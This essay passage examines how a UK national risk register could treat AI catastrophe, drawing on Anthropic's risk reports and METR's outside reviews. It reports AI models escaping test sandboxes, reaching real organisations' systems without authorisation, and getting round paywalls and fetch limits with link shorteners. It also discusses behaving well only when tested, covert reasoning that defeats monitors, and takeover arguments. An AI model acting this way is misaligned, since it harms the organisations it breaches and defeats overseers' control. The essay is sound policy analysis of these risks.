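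Terms like "very unlikely" need a fixed scale, such as the climate panel's. One reader might take the phrase to mean 1 in 10 and another 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold difference in the chance of a catastrophe. Anthropic supports the claim with several kinds of evidence, including experience with earlier models, an analysis of how it trained the new ones, and an assessment of their behaviour. Together, these are much weaker evidence if they share a flaw. One possible flaw, which Anthropic lists among the report's limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested could make several of these kinds of evidence misleading at once.

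METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, gave an outside opinion in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

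This is a stronger challenge than the NRA seems to have received for most of its history. The reviewers published their disagreement under their own names, and readers can see which part of the argument they rejected. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) reports that expert panels with independent chairs now review each national risk, but outsiders cannot read what those panels write.

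METR's position was still weak in that it depended on Anthropic. Jurkovic and colleagues described their work as relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The company could also have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but a right of veto can influence a reviewer even if nobody uses it. METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and because of them it thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An outsider with only the public version would therefore have been too optimistic.

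METR had much better access for a second assessment in November, which concerned how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had a legitimate reason, which was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and publishing that information might itself increase the danger. But readers still have to trust people who have seen the unredacted report, just as MPs in 2011 had to trust people who had seen the NRA.

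The panel's advice to use outside experts is sound but incomplete for AI. Government would also need a legal right to see the evidence, and reviewers would need protection from a company's veto. The panel had no reason to consider either, since the Cabinet Office already controlled the document the panel wanted experts to examine.

### How quickly an assessment goes out of date

AI models change much more from one risk register to the next than volcanoes or solar storms do. In its November assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) noted that this was happening despite calls from Anthropic's chief executive to slow down.

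Even a prompt review can be late at that speed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and covered the models that existed on 15 July, 16 weeks earlier. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that accelerates research.

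A warning threshold is meant to give people time to act, so it is much less useful if outsiders learn only months later that a model may have crossed it. The government updates its risk documents far more slowly than that. Ministers plan to publish the next analysis of chronic risks before the end of the present Parliament, which could be as late as 2029. The UK Government states in the first edition that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 64 to 256 in two years. An AI entry would need a date and a trigger for early revision, such as a model crossing one of its developer's own thresholds.

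### Near misses in the summer of 2026

The panel's sixth recommendation, to learn from near misses, applies well to AI because developers can keep a complete record of what their models do. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes the three cases the company found, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during tests of its hacking skills.

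The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed some in which Claude had internet access. In August staff found a fourth case, dating from January, among the missed transcripts. They then scanned about 481 million transcripts and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this wider search found the same four cases and nothing else as serious.

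Anthropic did more with its data than the Federal Aviation Administration did with its records of close encounters near Washington. But its scan of 481 million transcripts offers only limited reassurance. The scan found all four known cases, which shows with 95 per cent confidence only that it catches at least 47 per cent of such incidents. It also used one version of a model to judge the behaviour of other versions, which may share its blind spots.

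The four cases were not independent either. The same outside company had built all the tests, and each had a fault that connected it to the internet, although the instructions described a simulation with no connection. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in documents published with earlier models, so the warning signs were on record before the incidents came to light.

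In October the company reported milder behaviour from other tests and from its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the cases into four kinds:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
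- using link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so readers cannot check its judgement of the impact.

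If METR was right that the risk in July was low mainly because the models had limited ability, the same behaviour will become more dangerous as models improve, even if it becomes no more common. An AI company cannot count on its next model being much like the last, as an airline can with aircraft, so a low rate of harm from today's models is weak evidence about the models of two years from now.

Experts also disagree about what kind of failure these incidents were. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, observe that AI safety researchers have largely treated them as a crisis of alignment, and propose a position between those of the safety researchers and cybersecurity experts. Better isolation would be enough if the main problem were a badly configured test, but would help only for a while if more capable models keep looking for ways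 out. Anthropic's own explanation includes both problems, so it would be unwise to fix only the first.

### Warning signs that may disappear

The panel's third recommendation concerned warning signs, such as the tremors before an eruption. The nearest equivalent in AI is the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. A monitor can read this reasoning and raise an alarm if the model is planning something harmful.

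This sign may not last. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a view among AI safety researchers that alignment will become harder as agents learn to reason covertly, which would leave a monitor with less to read. In its August report, Anthropic lists as limitations that its models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow. A monitor that worked well on one model could therefore miss harmful plans in the next.

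A period without alarms is weaker evidence of safety when the monitor is less able to detect danger. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous, and the monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor would detect a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, a period without alarms reduces the estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would detect one only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate falls only to about 7 per cent. An evaluator who has not noticed that the detection rate has dropped will be far too confident that the model is safe.

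A volcano's tremors don't depend on whether scientists are watching, but an AI model may behave differently when a situation looks like a test. The panel's advice to have robust procedures for monitoring signs and acting on them still applies, but for AI somebody must also keep checking that the signs are reliable. Ministers could ask companies what share of the harmful behaviour planted by testers their monitors catch, and whether that share is falling.

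### Is it a low-probability risk at all?

Some researchers would reject the review's framework for AI because they think catastrophe is likely. In their 2025 book, subtitled *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers do not know how to give their intended aims to a system much more intelligent than people, and that such a system would win any conflict with humanity. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) described the summer's escapes as one of the main developments since the book's publication.

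The incidents support part of the argument, since models did pursue narrow goals in ways their developers had not wanted, but they do not establish that a more powerful system would kill everyone. Even if the risk is far below 90 per cent, the "low-probability" label is doubtful. The median estimate among AI researchers, 5 per cent, is higher than most people would tolerate for any other technology. In the table's middle row, a 50 per cent chance of building the system gives a 4 per cent risk over five years. Officials have put Britain's chance of a disease X pandemic at 5 to 25 per cent over the same period, and they plan for it without calling it improbable.

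AI also differs from a natural hazard because people decide whether to build it. Government cannot change the yearly chance of an eruption in Iceland, so it can only prepare. The chance of an AI catastrophe depends on what companies build, how carefully they test it, and whether governments stop them. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that people could choose not to use geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. For other dangerous technologies, they expected commercial benefits to give people strong incentives to go ahead. A register that records only likelihood and impact can obscure how much such a risk depends on human decisions.

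This also makes forecasts harder to judge afterwards. A high estimate might persuade governments to slow AI development and so prevent the catastrophe. Officials should therefore state what they assume about future policy, and give one estimate for present policies and another for stricter ones.

There is also a serious case for leaving AI catastrophe out of the register. Its main readers are emergency planners, who can store water and arrange shelter but can do nothing about human extinction. Estimates of the risk differ so much that a published figure might depend mainly on which experts the department invited. McCallum warned of hype and scaremongering when he raised the subject. Including one speculative disaster would also make it hard to refuse others.

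These objections are strong for extinction but much weaker for smaller emergencies. AI agents have already escaped from tests and entered another company's systems, so a larger incident of this kind is plausible. A department could write a scenario in which agents spread through several cloud computing services, forcing companies to shut down systems that hospitals and banks use. Planners could then work out who has the authority to order a shutdown, how long hospitals could manage without those systems, and how anyone would confirm that no copies of the agents were still running. They could do this without agreeing on a probability, as in a reverse stress test. Preventing extinction, however, would depend on decisions that companies and governments make before anyone builds a system capable of causing it.
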